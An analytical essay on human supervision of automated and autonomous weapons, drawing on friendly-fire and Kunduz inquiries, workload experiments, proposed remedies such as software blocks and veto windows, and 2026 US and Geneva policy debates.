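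The missile used its own seeker to find a target in the last part of its flight. Instead of a ballistic missile, the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's published summary instead states that two Patriot batteries mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. It gives no further detail. In Hawley's account, the system was tracking an object that did not exist, so nobody mistook the jet for anything. If Hawley is right, the director removed a safeguard without realizing it. A display that showed what "ready" would do in the current mode might have helped the director, but clearer labels for aircraft would not have.

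An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight and he had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias because the board knew how the engagement had ended, which made the evidence for stopping it look clearer than it had at the time. He thinks both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific authorization for each engagement. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that. Hawley thinks the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. An inquiry into friendly fire is unlikely to account for the danger such a restriction creates. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, illustrates this danger with a fictional US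 destroyer that is hit by missiles while its defences are set to wait for an operator's permission.

### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board judged that eight of these engagements succeeded and that the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same period.

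Patriot crews fired in only eleven engagements, nine against real missiles and two that destroyed friendly aircraft, so almost one engagement in five was a mistake. There were 41,000 friendly flights, so one in 20,500 was lost. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Under those conditions, even a system that very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile will produce a substantial share of false alarms.

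An operator may trust the system because it identifies nearly all aircraft correctly, but the decision to fire depends on how often the objects it labels hostile really are hostile. The Defense Science Board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which most objects would be hostile, but not the crowded skies of 2003.

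### Hawley on how the Army prepared its crews

Hawley traces the problem to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot has to work in lower, busier airspace, where its rules were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army originally advised against using automatic mode. It changed this advice after using the mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, despite anecdotal reports that Patriot had come close to hitting friendly aircraft.

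The Army then cut training and used less experienced crews, because it believed automation demanded less of them. Crews qualified by carrying out set drills correctly. These drills did not teach them when to doubt the computer, so the Army was in practice teaching a form of automation bias. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a "de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require of the operator.

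The evidence on workload is less clear. The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". That description is closer to the quiet four-hour mission that Hart studied than to the high-tempo sessions at MIT. Neither the British board nor the public summary of the Defense Science Board's report lists workload as a cause. Hawley mentions the extra monitoring that automation brings, but puts more weight on complacency, poor training and the difficulty of rebuilding situation awareness in seconds.

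Hawley's diagnosis carries weight partly because he made it early. He warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Still, he is reporting the success of his own prediction, and he admits that specialists in his field are much better at predicting the kinds of errors than their number or timing. He also says that similar incidents continued in later tests when operators faced situations outside their training, but gives no count.

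### Two warships

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the attack came only about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation report, completed in 1988, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a military code.

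The captain believed he was defending his ship against a fighter. The ship's displays showed the correct data, but people misread it and passed on incorrect information. Fogarty thought that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. He came closer to blaming workload than the investigators of the Patriot shootdowns did, though stress and workload differ.

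The crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. US jets were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* after a strike on the Houthis in Yemen, who had answered with drones and missiles. The cruiser's crew mistook two of the jets for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile reached them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

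The crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly, and the data link it shared with the jets had been down for about three hours that evening. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch took over while the jets were returning and did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning. A friendly jet that appeared as "unknown" therefore seemed more suspicious to them than it should have. TWZ adds that the cruiser had not helped plan the strike and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

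The captain decided to shoot, so this was not an autonomous weapon acting alone. Investigators concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

An order to stop would have had very little time to take effect. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain, who could have called off the attack, did not do so for almost five minutes. Even an order given after two minutes would have come too late to prevent either launch. According to TWZ, other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

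Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary, claims that one operator on the cruiser correctly identified the jet from its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and that the report got stuck in the computer system. If so, someone on board had information that could have prevented the attack, and saying it aloud might have been enough. The claim needs confirmation from the investigation itself.

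The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" (colleagues challenging a doubtful decision), but does not mention workload. Press accounts of the full report mention related factors. Air Force Times mentions distractions among the people on watch, and Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian news site, says investigators thought crew fatigue may have played a role. Breaking Defense (2025) describes very high pressure and operational tempo, but across all four mishaps the Navy investigated from that deployment, including a collision with a merchant ship.

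### A no-strike list that did not reach the crew

The attack on the hospital at Kunduz, in Afghanistan, is the clearest case of a specific restriction that failed. On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a trauma centre run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. A human crew on board aimed and fired the guns.

The hospital was on the US military's no-strike list. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, presented the main findings of the military investigation in November 2015. The crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing and did not have the list on board. Part of the aircraft's communications then failed, so they could not receive updates in flight. The crew was looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had occupied. The coordinates they entered pointed to an open field, and they settled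 on the hospital because it roughly matched the description of the building.

The crew's headquarters still had a chance to prevent the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew sent it the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters did have the no-strike list, but nobody there realized that the coordinates matched an entry. The charity telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack, but headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

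For the crew, the restriction failed at the first of the six steps between an order and its effect, because it was never shown to them. Headquarters had the list but failed to match it to the target. Campbell named fatigue and high operational tempo as contributing factors, which makes this the only one of the five cases in which an official account clearly cites something like workload. US Central Command's report, published in April 2016, concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime.

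Soldiers can also break a rule they know. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US Army unit had orders not to fire beyond a certain boundary and not to fire unless fired upon. *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how the troops failed to establish where they were, crossed the boundary, and shot at people they took for Iraqis, killing one American soldier and wounding another.

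### Which failures were missed restrictions?

| Case | Where the protection failed | Did officials publicly name workload? |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | The crew misread correct data and identified the airliner wrongly | Not by name, but stress and fixation on a task |
| Tornado, 2003 | The computer identified the aircraft wrongly, and the rules allowed the shot | No |
| F/A-18, 2003 | An officer lifted a safeguard by accident (Hawley), or the batteries identified the jet wrongly (Central Command) | No |
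| Kunduz, 2015 | The no-strike list never reached the crew, and headquarters did not match it to the target | Fatigue and high operational tempo |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | The crew identified the jets wrongly, and nobody stopped the attack in time | Not in the Navy's public summary |

These errors differ from those in the MIT study, where participants attacked a known target even though it had been cancelled. Most of the real crews were wrong about what they were attacking. They all had a general duty to spare friendly forces and civilians, but they believed it did not apply to the object on their screen. The crew that attacked the Tornado would have fired even if they had read every message immediately.

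None of the five official accounts describes an operator who overlooked a cancellation on their own screen. At Kunduz the no-strike list did not reach the operators' screens, and the nearest equivalent is the unheard calls on the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown. The real cases are therefore much stronger evidence that supervision by trained people can fail within minutes than that operators miss restrictions shown to them.

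### What accident inquiries cannot show

Investigators study attacks that went wrong, so their reports do not reveal how often operators under the same conditions got it right. Suppose that operators were busy in four out of five mistaken attacks. It is tempting to conclude that being busy is dangerous, but that depends on how often they are busy when they make decisions in general:

Relative risk = (errors when busy / errors when not busy) ÷ (decisions when busy / decisions when not busy)

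The first ratio is 4/1, or 4. If operators make half their decisions when they are busy, the second ratio is 1, and being busy makes an error four times as likely. If they make 80% of their decisions when busy, the second ratio is also 4, and being busy makes no difference. Air-defence crews are probably busy during most real attacks, so the 80% case is a serious possibility.

Nobody has published the number of correct decisions. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft in 2003, but its public summary does not report how often the computer raised a false alarm and the crew rightly held fire. In a rare public example of such a case, the cruiser *Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet that night but did not shoot. The public knows this only because investigators were examining its attacks on the other two.

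The causes are also hard to separate. The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado, and more than one of them may have been necessary. The board concluded that a working IFF would have prevented the shootdown, and that a short delay by the crew probably would have too. Nobody can calculate from one accident how to divide the blame between the two. The Defense Science Board acknowledged that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

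If an official list of causes omits workload, that is only weak evidence that workload did not matter. None of the inquiries had a measure of how busy the operators were, such as the response times recorded in experiments. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis about the Tornado, explains why investigators may also fail to look. Many accident analyses trace a chain of events backwards and stop when they reach an operator who did something wrong, because it is difficult to find a single event that caused a person's decision. Heavy workload is an ongoing condition, so it is easy to leave out of such a chain. Investigators who know that a crew erred may also make the opposite mistake and see stress in behaviour that would have seemed normal if the target had been hostile.

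Secrecy further limits the evidence. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*), and the full version of the Defense Science Board's report is classified. The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions about the *Gettysburg*. Armed forces could learn more about workload by using their own records to compare how busy crews were during mistaken attacks and during attacks they called off.

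## What would reduce these errors?

Whether a remedy helps depends on which step failed. At Kunduz, the crew sent headquarters the hospital's coordinates about a minute before opening fire. A program that compared those coordinates with the no-strike list could have flagged the match in time. The same check would not have saved the Tornado, which was not on any such list.

Researchers have tested parts of several remedies, mostly with students or on tasks without weapons. Nobody appears to have tested a remedy by cancelling targets and counting how many the operators still destroyed. An experimenter would need about 205 cancellations each with and without the remedy to detect a halving of the high-tempo error rate at MIT, even if the errors were independent.

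### Marking the target itself

At MIT, cancellations arrived in a chat window, and the operator had to work out which aircraft each one concerned. Software could instead cross out the target on the map, flag the aircraft heading for it, and repeat the cancellation in the box that requests approval or announces weapon release. The operator would then see the cancellation just before the attack, without having to remember it or match a number to an aircraft.

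A large new cross should work better than a slightly different symbol, because participants in Durlach and Chen's study never missed a new icon but often missed a change of symbol. The cross also has to stay on the screen, because students in Wilson and colleagues' study often forgot orders that had appeared beside the correct aircraft.

Almirao, da Silva and colleagues (2007) planned displays along these lines in *Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams*. They worked out what the drone operators in a team protecting a convoy would need to see, including no-fly zones and other limits on an area. They did not test whether their design prevented errors.

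A mark can mislead if the data behind it are wrong. If an officer mistypes the target number, the software crosses out the wrong target, and the barred one looks permitted. Operators who have learned to rely on the crosses may be less inclined to check whether that target is barred.

### Requiring an acknowledgement

The software can keep a cancellation on the screen until the operator confirms it, and sound the alert again if they don't. Almirao and colleagues planned a similar reminder for operators who take too long to start classifying a possible threat. If the operator still doesn't respond, the system can alert the commander. This mainly helps with messages that the operator never notices or never receives, because headquarters learns that something is wrong while it can still act.

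Clicking to acknowledge an order proves little on its own, as the experiment by Wilson and colleagues showed. A better acknowledgement would require the operator to carry out part of the order, such as selecting the cancelled target and removing it from the aircraft's plan. The software could then catch mistakes such as removing Target 12 instead of Target 21.

Each acknowledgement also takes time. If operators must acknowledge every weather notice, their queue grows and they learn to click without reading. It would make sense to require acknowledgement only for orders that bar an attack.

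### Software that refuses to attack

A stronger remedy is to prevent the weapon from attacking a barred target until the operator deliberately lifts the block. The MIT simulator did this for its own operating rules, but not for cancellations. A block could protect the target even if the operator never saw the message, misread it, forgot it or ran out of time.

A software block also moves part of the decision to an earlier and usually calmer moment. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, recommends moving decisions earlier more generally. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan shifted more of the work of protecting civilians to the planning stage, for instance by establishing what normal civilian activity in an area looked like. CNA's analysis suggests that civilian casualties fell with no apparent loss of mission effectiveness. This evidence is encouraging,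 but it comes from one war in which other things were changing too, and the force was not using software blocks.

The main objection is that the machine's copy of the rules can be out of date, but the operator's knowledge can be out of date for the same reason. In the invented case of Aircraft 3, the cancellation took three minutes to get from the targeting staff to the operator's screen. With a direct data link, the software could have blocked the attack as soon as headquarters cancelled the target. If the software never receives the cancellation, an operator who still reads the messages is no worse off than without the software.

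The real danger is that operators stop reading them. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

Wrong attacks = (1 − *b*)*w* + *bl*

Here *b* is the share of restrictions that reach the software correctly and in time, *w* is the share of barred attacks that go ahead when there is no block, and *l* is the share of blocks that operators wrongly lift. In the earlier example of 100 barred attacks, 28 went ahead under management by exception and 8 under management by consent. If the software receives 95% of restrictions and operators wrongly lift 2% of the blocks, wrong attacks under exception fall from 28 to about 3. If operators also rely on the block so completely that they catch nothing themselves, *w* rises to 100% and there are about 7 wrong attacks. On that pessimistic assumption, the software would have to receive about 74% of restrictions to allow fewer wrong attacks than exception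 without a block, and about 94% to allow fewer than consent without one.

An outdated copy of the rules of engagement can block an attack that a commander has since permitted. The operator can lift the block, but if most blocks are mistakes, operators will learn to lift them by habit. Showing the reason for each block and when the rules were last updated would help operators tell which blocks to take seriously.

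The choice is harder when the aircraft loses communications. The software can either treat the last known permissions as still valid or block attacks until contact returns. Blocking attacks is safer for the depot, but an enemy could then disable the aircraft's weapons by jamming its link. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group that wants the law to limit autonomous attacks, accepts that the military case for autonomy is strongest in such conditions, but says they are also the most dangerous because nobody can recall the weapon.

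Another objection is that some rules require judgment. Software can compare a target number or a location with a list, but it cannot determine that way whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A list also cannot correct a mistaken identification. CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA also warns against treating obedience to rules as proof of safety, and cites an early finding that self-driving cars crashed five times as often as ordinary cars even though they were never at fault. These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't justify letting an aircraft bomb a target whose number is on a list of cancelled targets.

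Lifting a block should only make an attack possible again, and firing should require a separate action. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, an officer ordered launchers back to ready without realizing that one would fire immediately.

### Longer veto windows

More time helps operators who are slow or busy. The queue model from earlier gives a rough idea of how much, if tasks still take ten seconds on average:

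| Time to respond | Late if busy 50% of the time | Late if busy 80% of the time | Late if the operator drops everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 78% | 90% | 61% |
| 30 seconds | 22% | 55% | 5% |
| 60 seconds | 5% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 120 seconds | 0.2% | 9% | Almost 0% |

The first two columns of percentages assume that the operator takes tasks in order. A simple veto may need much less than ten seconds. If it takes two seconds on average and the operator interrupts all other work for it, only 8% of responses miss a five-second deadline. That figure excludes the time needed to notice the warning.

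A longer window does not help with misread orders, and it can make forgotten ones more likely. For a fixed target, commanders could often avoid the deadline by having the aircraft circle until someone approves the attack.

### Would a legal minimum of five seconds help?

In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

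ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of its sources is a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp the traffic around them. A driver looks at one road, while an operator with four aircraft may first have to find the right aircraft and then check whether an order bars the attack. Durlach and Chen's participants took nearly eight seconds just to notice that a message counter had gone up.

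The MIT experiment also suggests that the proposed minimum of five seconds is too short. Operators under management by exception had up to 30 seconds' warning before arming and up to 30 more before firing, yet the computer still destroyed two cancelled targets in about 15 opportunities. Two errors are too few to show how long the window should be.

ARI calls five seconds the lower end of what is workable, and acknowledges that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine. But it also says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot take in a recommendation and override it, so five seconds would not be enough. ARI says the operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds, while the Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute. If the ministry is right, the crew fired despite having far more time than the law would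 have guaranteed.

The military objection is that delay in defence leads to deaths. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, and the crew may need that distance for a second shot if the first one misses. ARI's exemption largely answers this objection, but it would probably cover systems like Patriot. The Patriot shootdowns are ARI's main examples of failed supervision, so much of the evidence for the law would come from systems it doesn't cover.

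A five-second delay would barely hinder a planned strike on a depot, but it would not achieve much. A delay alone would not make human approval the default, although ARI says the rule would. A weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless somebody objects is still under management by exception, so the law would have to require approval explicitly. Lawmakers could also set different minimum delays for different uses, with minutes for fixed targets and no fixed minimum for incoming missiles.

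### Automation that adapts to workload

An adaptive system estimates how busy the operator is and changes how much it does. Brand and Schulte (2021) built one for military helicopter crews who also direct several drones from the cockpit. It behaves like an extra crew member and adjusts its help to the crew's workload and their current and upcoming tasks. They evaluated a prototype in a helicopter simulator. For an operator supervising armed aircraft, such a system might handle fuel warnings and hold back routine questions when a cancellation arrives.

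It matters which tasks the system takes over. If it relieves a busy operator by switching from management by consent to management by exception, it removes the protection against late responses just when the operator is most likely to be late. The opposite switch would be safer for barred targets but would delay more permitted attacks. Either switch could also leave the operator unsure which mode is active, which Hawley suspects happened in the F/A-18 shootdown.

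Tools meant to help operators can also add to their work. The active display at MIT was meant to relieve busy periods but produced the worst overall performance. Mitchell and colleagues think it led operators to try to perfect the schedules of all four aircraft when they should have dealt with the next few minutes.

An adaptive system may be easier to work with if it shows what it is doing. *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues, 2018) reports that this improved people's situation awareness and made the system seem more intelligent and more human. That impression might be a drawback, since the participants at Merced who followed a useless robot believed it was more capable than they were.

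### Explaining the machine's plan

Researchers call a system transparent when its display shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, about half of them military. In six of the experiments, participants judged a machine's proposals, much as an operator does under management by consent.

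The results of these six experiments are fairly encouraging. In three of the four that measured accuracy, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones when the machine explained its proposals. The fourth found no difference. None reported a change in workload. Responses were faster in two experiments, slower in one and unchanged in another.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* reports one of the more demanding tests, in which participants directed several uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended one plan and offered another as a second choice. At each level of explanation, its recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions. Such frequent errors give participants a good reason to check the recommendations, which operators of a more reliable system may not have.

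In two of the six experiments, people checked plans against something they had been told beforehand. In one, they chose the proposal for uncrewed vehicles that best met a set of criteria, and explanations apparently made their choices more accurate. In the other, they looked for breaches of constraints on a drone mission flown together with a helicopter. This comes closest to checking an attack against a restriction. Participants checked the plans faster with explanations, and their workload did not change, but van de Merwe and colleagues do not seem to report any gain in accuracy from this experiment. Participants also did better on questions that tested their situation awareness, but they did not rate their own awareness any higher.

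Explanations can also lead people to check less. Airline pilots who received explanations for a suggested diversion verified the plan less often. The screen may already have shown them what they needed, or they may have trusted the plan too readily. In another experiment, licensed nuclear plant operators got separate displays showing the activities of a program that ran the whole plant. They became worse at noticing when something went wrong, possibly because the new displays drew their attention away from the plant. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that displays explaining an AI system add complexity and can weaken human control.

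Most of the experiments in the review used people without professional experience of the task, and some had as few as ten participants. Explanations are also less useful when a restriction arrives late. If the machine has not received a cancellation, it can explain clearly and accurately why the route, fuel and timing make sense for a plan to bomb the cancelled target. The operator would learn more from a note that the plan reflects orders received up to 12:09.

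### Fewer vehicles or a second person

Giving an operator fewer vehicles shortens the queue of tasks. Suppose four aircraft keep an operator busy 80% of the time and each accounts for a quarter of the work. In the queue model, the chance of missing a 30-second deadline falls from 55% with four aircraft to 30% with three and 17% with two.

Giving each operator fewer aircraft would also help them notice when one needs attention. Mitchell and colleagues found that most waiting time came from operators not realizing that an aircraft needed them, and concluded that this sets a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. They did not vary the number of aircraft, so they could not determine that limit from their experiment. Going from four aircraft per operator to two doubles the number of operators a force must train and pay, and operators may have so little to do on a quiet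 mission that their attention drifts.

A force could instead add a second person who reads incoming orders or approves each attack. If two people each miss 10% of restrictions independently, 1% get past both. Their misses are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If half of the restrictions the first person misses never reached the screen, a second person looking at the same screen can't catch them, and the pair still misses more than 5%. The second person should get the orders through a separate channel. They also have to be willing to object, which too few people on the *Gettysburg* apparently were.

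In the team that Almirao and colleagues describe, a commander oversees three operators. The commander is responsible for keeping their workload manageable, can move a drone from one operator to another, and can help identify a target when an operator asks. A separate strike team carries out the attacks, so a late cancellation would have to reach that team too. Involving more people means more of them can catch an error, but a restriction can also get lost at each handover.

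### Training with late changes

Operators could practise receiving cancellations during busy spells and seconds before release, including when the machine recommends the barred attack. This would teach them where restrictions appear and how long it takes to stop an aircraft, and get them used to breaking off a routine. Hawley's criticism of the Patriot drills suggests that operators should also practise with ambiguous cases and false alarms, so that they learn when to doubt the computer.

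The evidence that practising late cancellations reduces these errors is indirect. Some of the trained soldiers tested by Camacho and colleagues fired even after recognising that they should not. At MIT, participants practised every type of re-planning event beforehand and still destroyed eight barred targets. Neither experiment compared people who had practised late cancellations with people who had not.

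Frequent drills might also prepare operators for the wrong conditions. Trainees who receive a cancellation every few minutes will be watching for the next one, while a real crew may go for weeks without any. Instructors could make some exercises long and uneventful, without saying when or whether a cancellation will come. Crews would also need to retrain whenever the software changed. Puscas points out that this is a particular problem with systems that keep learning after they enter service, because operators may be relying on an outdated understanding of the machine.

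## Does the evidence cover what current systems and policies ask of operators?

Researchers know very little about how operators decide to deploy a lethal autonomous weapon, a decision that comes before any chance to miss a restriction. In *Operator decision-making in the deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Shekh, Wiggins and Morrison (2025) screened 642 publications for studies of the factors that influence this decision. They found none that directly examined the decisions of operators in the field. Most of the publications dealt with the governance, design or development of the weapons.

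The paper is a scoping review, which maps what others have studied without combining their results into an estimate. Its main search covered Scopus, ProQuest and Web of Science, databases that mostly index academic work. If an armed force has studied its own operators, it may have kept the results secret, and these databases would not include them.

Shekh and colleagues' review sorted the gaps with the Socio-Technical Framework (SOTEF), which treats people, machines and the organisation around them as parts of one system. It lists five: organisational culture, training, system characteristics, human factors and operational demands. Workload could come under either of the last two, but Hawley blames the Patriot shootdowns partly on poor training, which suggests that researchers should not study workload alone.

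Deciding to deploy a weapon is also different from deciding to stop one. The MIT experiment is about stopping attacks, and its participants were not field operators, so it doesn't fill the gap that Shekh and colleagues found. The experiment is still relevant, because someone who deploys a weapon may have to call it off minutes later.

### How many vehicles does one operator supervise?

Each participant at MIT supervised four aircraft. Armed forces publish few comparable figures for the systems they field or test today, but in March 2023 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the US Air Force, said planners were assuming two uncrewed combat aircraft for each advanced fighter. The first prototypes flew in 2025. A fighter pilot would direct fewer aircraft than the MIT participants did, but would have to do so while flying. Planners used Kendall's figure to work out how many aircraft to buy, and nobody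 had measured whether it was a safe limit.

Studies of easier tasks report much higher numbers. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently. The operators were five reservists with four to seven years' experience of military drones. They monitored the drones' technical health and had no weapons to release.

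At first, each operator looked after five drones. They compared 13 readings per drone with a printed checklist, and the screen showed only one drone's data at a time. Checking one drone took about five minutes. The operators found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

Porat and colleagues then put all the drones' data on the screen together and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The time to check a drone fell to two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. Performance stayed about the same when the researchers doubled the number of drones to ten. How many drones one person can monitor therefore depends heavily on the display.

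The new display helped operators notice faults, but it did not shorten the 13 minutes they had needed on average to find a fault's source. They also still needed about three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route, which is all the time the operator had in the invented case of Aircraft 3.

To test more than ten drones, Porat and colleagues removed the location readings from the task, so the operators no longer had to watch where the drones were going. All five operators tried the displays in the same order, at least a month apart, so practice may explain part of their improvement. The figure of 15 is good evidence that people can watch many drones for engine trouble, but it is little evidence about whether they could match a late cancellation to one of 15 armed aircraft.

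When operators also had to manage the drones' missions and payloads (onboard equipment such as cameras), the limit dropped to three drones. A team generally did better than one person with the same number of drones, although a single operator seemed to do better when the tasks were similar or the search areas overlapped. Porat and colleagues also cite a warning by Hancock and others that showing one person can control several drones does not prove that systems should be designed that way.

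If a force did give one operator 15 armed aircraft, and the operator spent 20 seconds on each in turn, it would take five minutes to return to the first, compared with 80 seconds for four aircraft. Without an alarm, the operator could miss a 30-second veto window that opened and closed between checks.

Cancellations would also arrive more often. The busy MIT session had three in half an hour for four aircraft. At the same rate per aircraft, 15 aircraft would produce about 11 in half an hour, or one every two minutes and 40 seconds. If the operator failed on 19% of them, which was the uncertain failure rate at high tempo at MIT, about two targets would be wrongly destroyed every half hour. A busier operator would probably fail more often.

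Better automation could take over much of the operator's work, but it can also add to it. Porat and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cummings and others varied how often a computer re-planned the work of several uncrewed vehicles. Frequent re-planning could raise the operator's workload and make the whole system perform worse. An operator who has to review a new plan every minute has less time to read orders from headquarters.

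### What US policy expects

The Pentagon set out US policy on these weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and adjusted in 2017 and 2023. Brennan Deveraux (2026), a researcher at the US Army War College, calls the directive highly restrictive about development in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph on how the armed forces should use such weapons. Requests for approval go through several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The people who work with the system must also be able to understand, audit and explain it.

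Deveraux finds that the directive gives limited guidance on how to use the weapons. It specifies who must approve a new weapon, but not what commanders must do before they activate one.

The directive sets no maximum number of weapons per operator. A weapon could pass its tests with one attentive person watching each vehicle and then enter service with one person watching eight. The requirement that people can explain the system doesn't prevent this, because an operator may be able to explain after the mission why each of eight aircraft acted as it did, even if they couldn't follow all eight at the time.

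The 2023 version of the directive was in force when Deveraux wrote in January 2026. The White House review of the directive could change its wording, and a workload standard would be a useful addition. For example, the standard could require testers to show that operators still catch late cancellations while supervising the full number of vehicles.

### What countries agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

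On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized them a week later, according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a requirement for control and human judgement, with details of how people exercise it. Others cover reducing risks at each stage of a weapon's life and responsibility for its use.

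Even the position of the word "human" was disputed. The experts' working draft of December 2025, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended linking "human" to both nouns. The summary by In den Bosch has "control and human judgment" instead. Read strictly, that phrase requires a person to exercise judgement but leaves open whether a person or a program exercises control.

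Governments also disagree about how strict the requirement is. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day of the experts' talks that it did not read the text as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood one paragraph to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorized beforehand. On that reading, a commander could apparently approve a mission at noon and let the weapon attack at one o'clock with nobody watching for cancellations. Russia wanted to leave the forms and methods of control to each state. Austria joined the consensus but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

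The experts' definition may exclude much of the work that the experiments studied. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses objects to attack from a general category, but apparently not one that can attack only a specific group of targets, such as a formation that personnel have picked out. The simulated aircraft at MIT attacked targets that people had assigned to them, so they would probably fall outside the definition even when the computer fired without approval. A rule for autonomous weapons might then not apply to an operator who misses a cancellation for one of those aircraft.

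One proposal would have reduced the number of late cancellations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and returns to civilian use before the strike. A tank is much less likely to change status in this way, so the operator would have fewer changes to catch. Earlier drafts included the restriction, but the draft of July 2026 did not. The restriction would not have helped with targets that headquarters cancels for other reasons, such as an attack planned by another formation.

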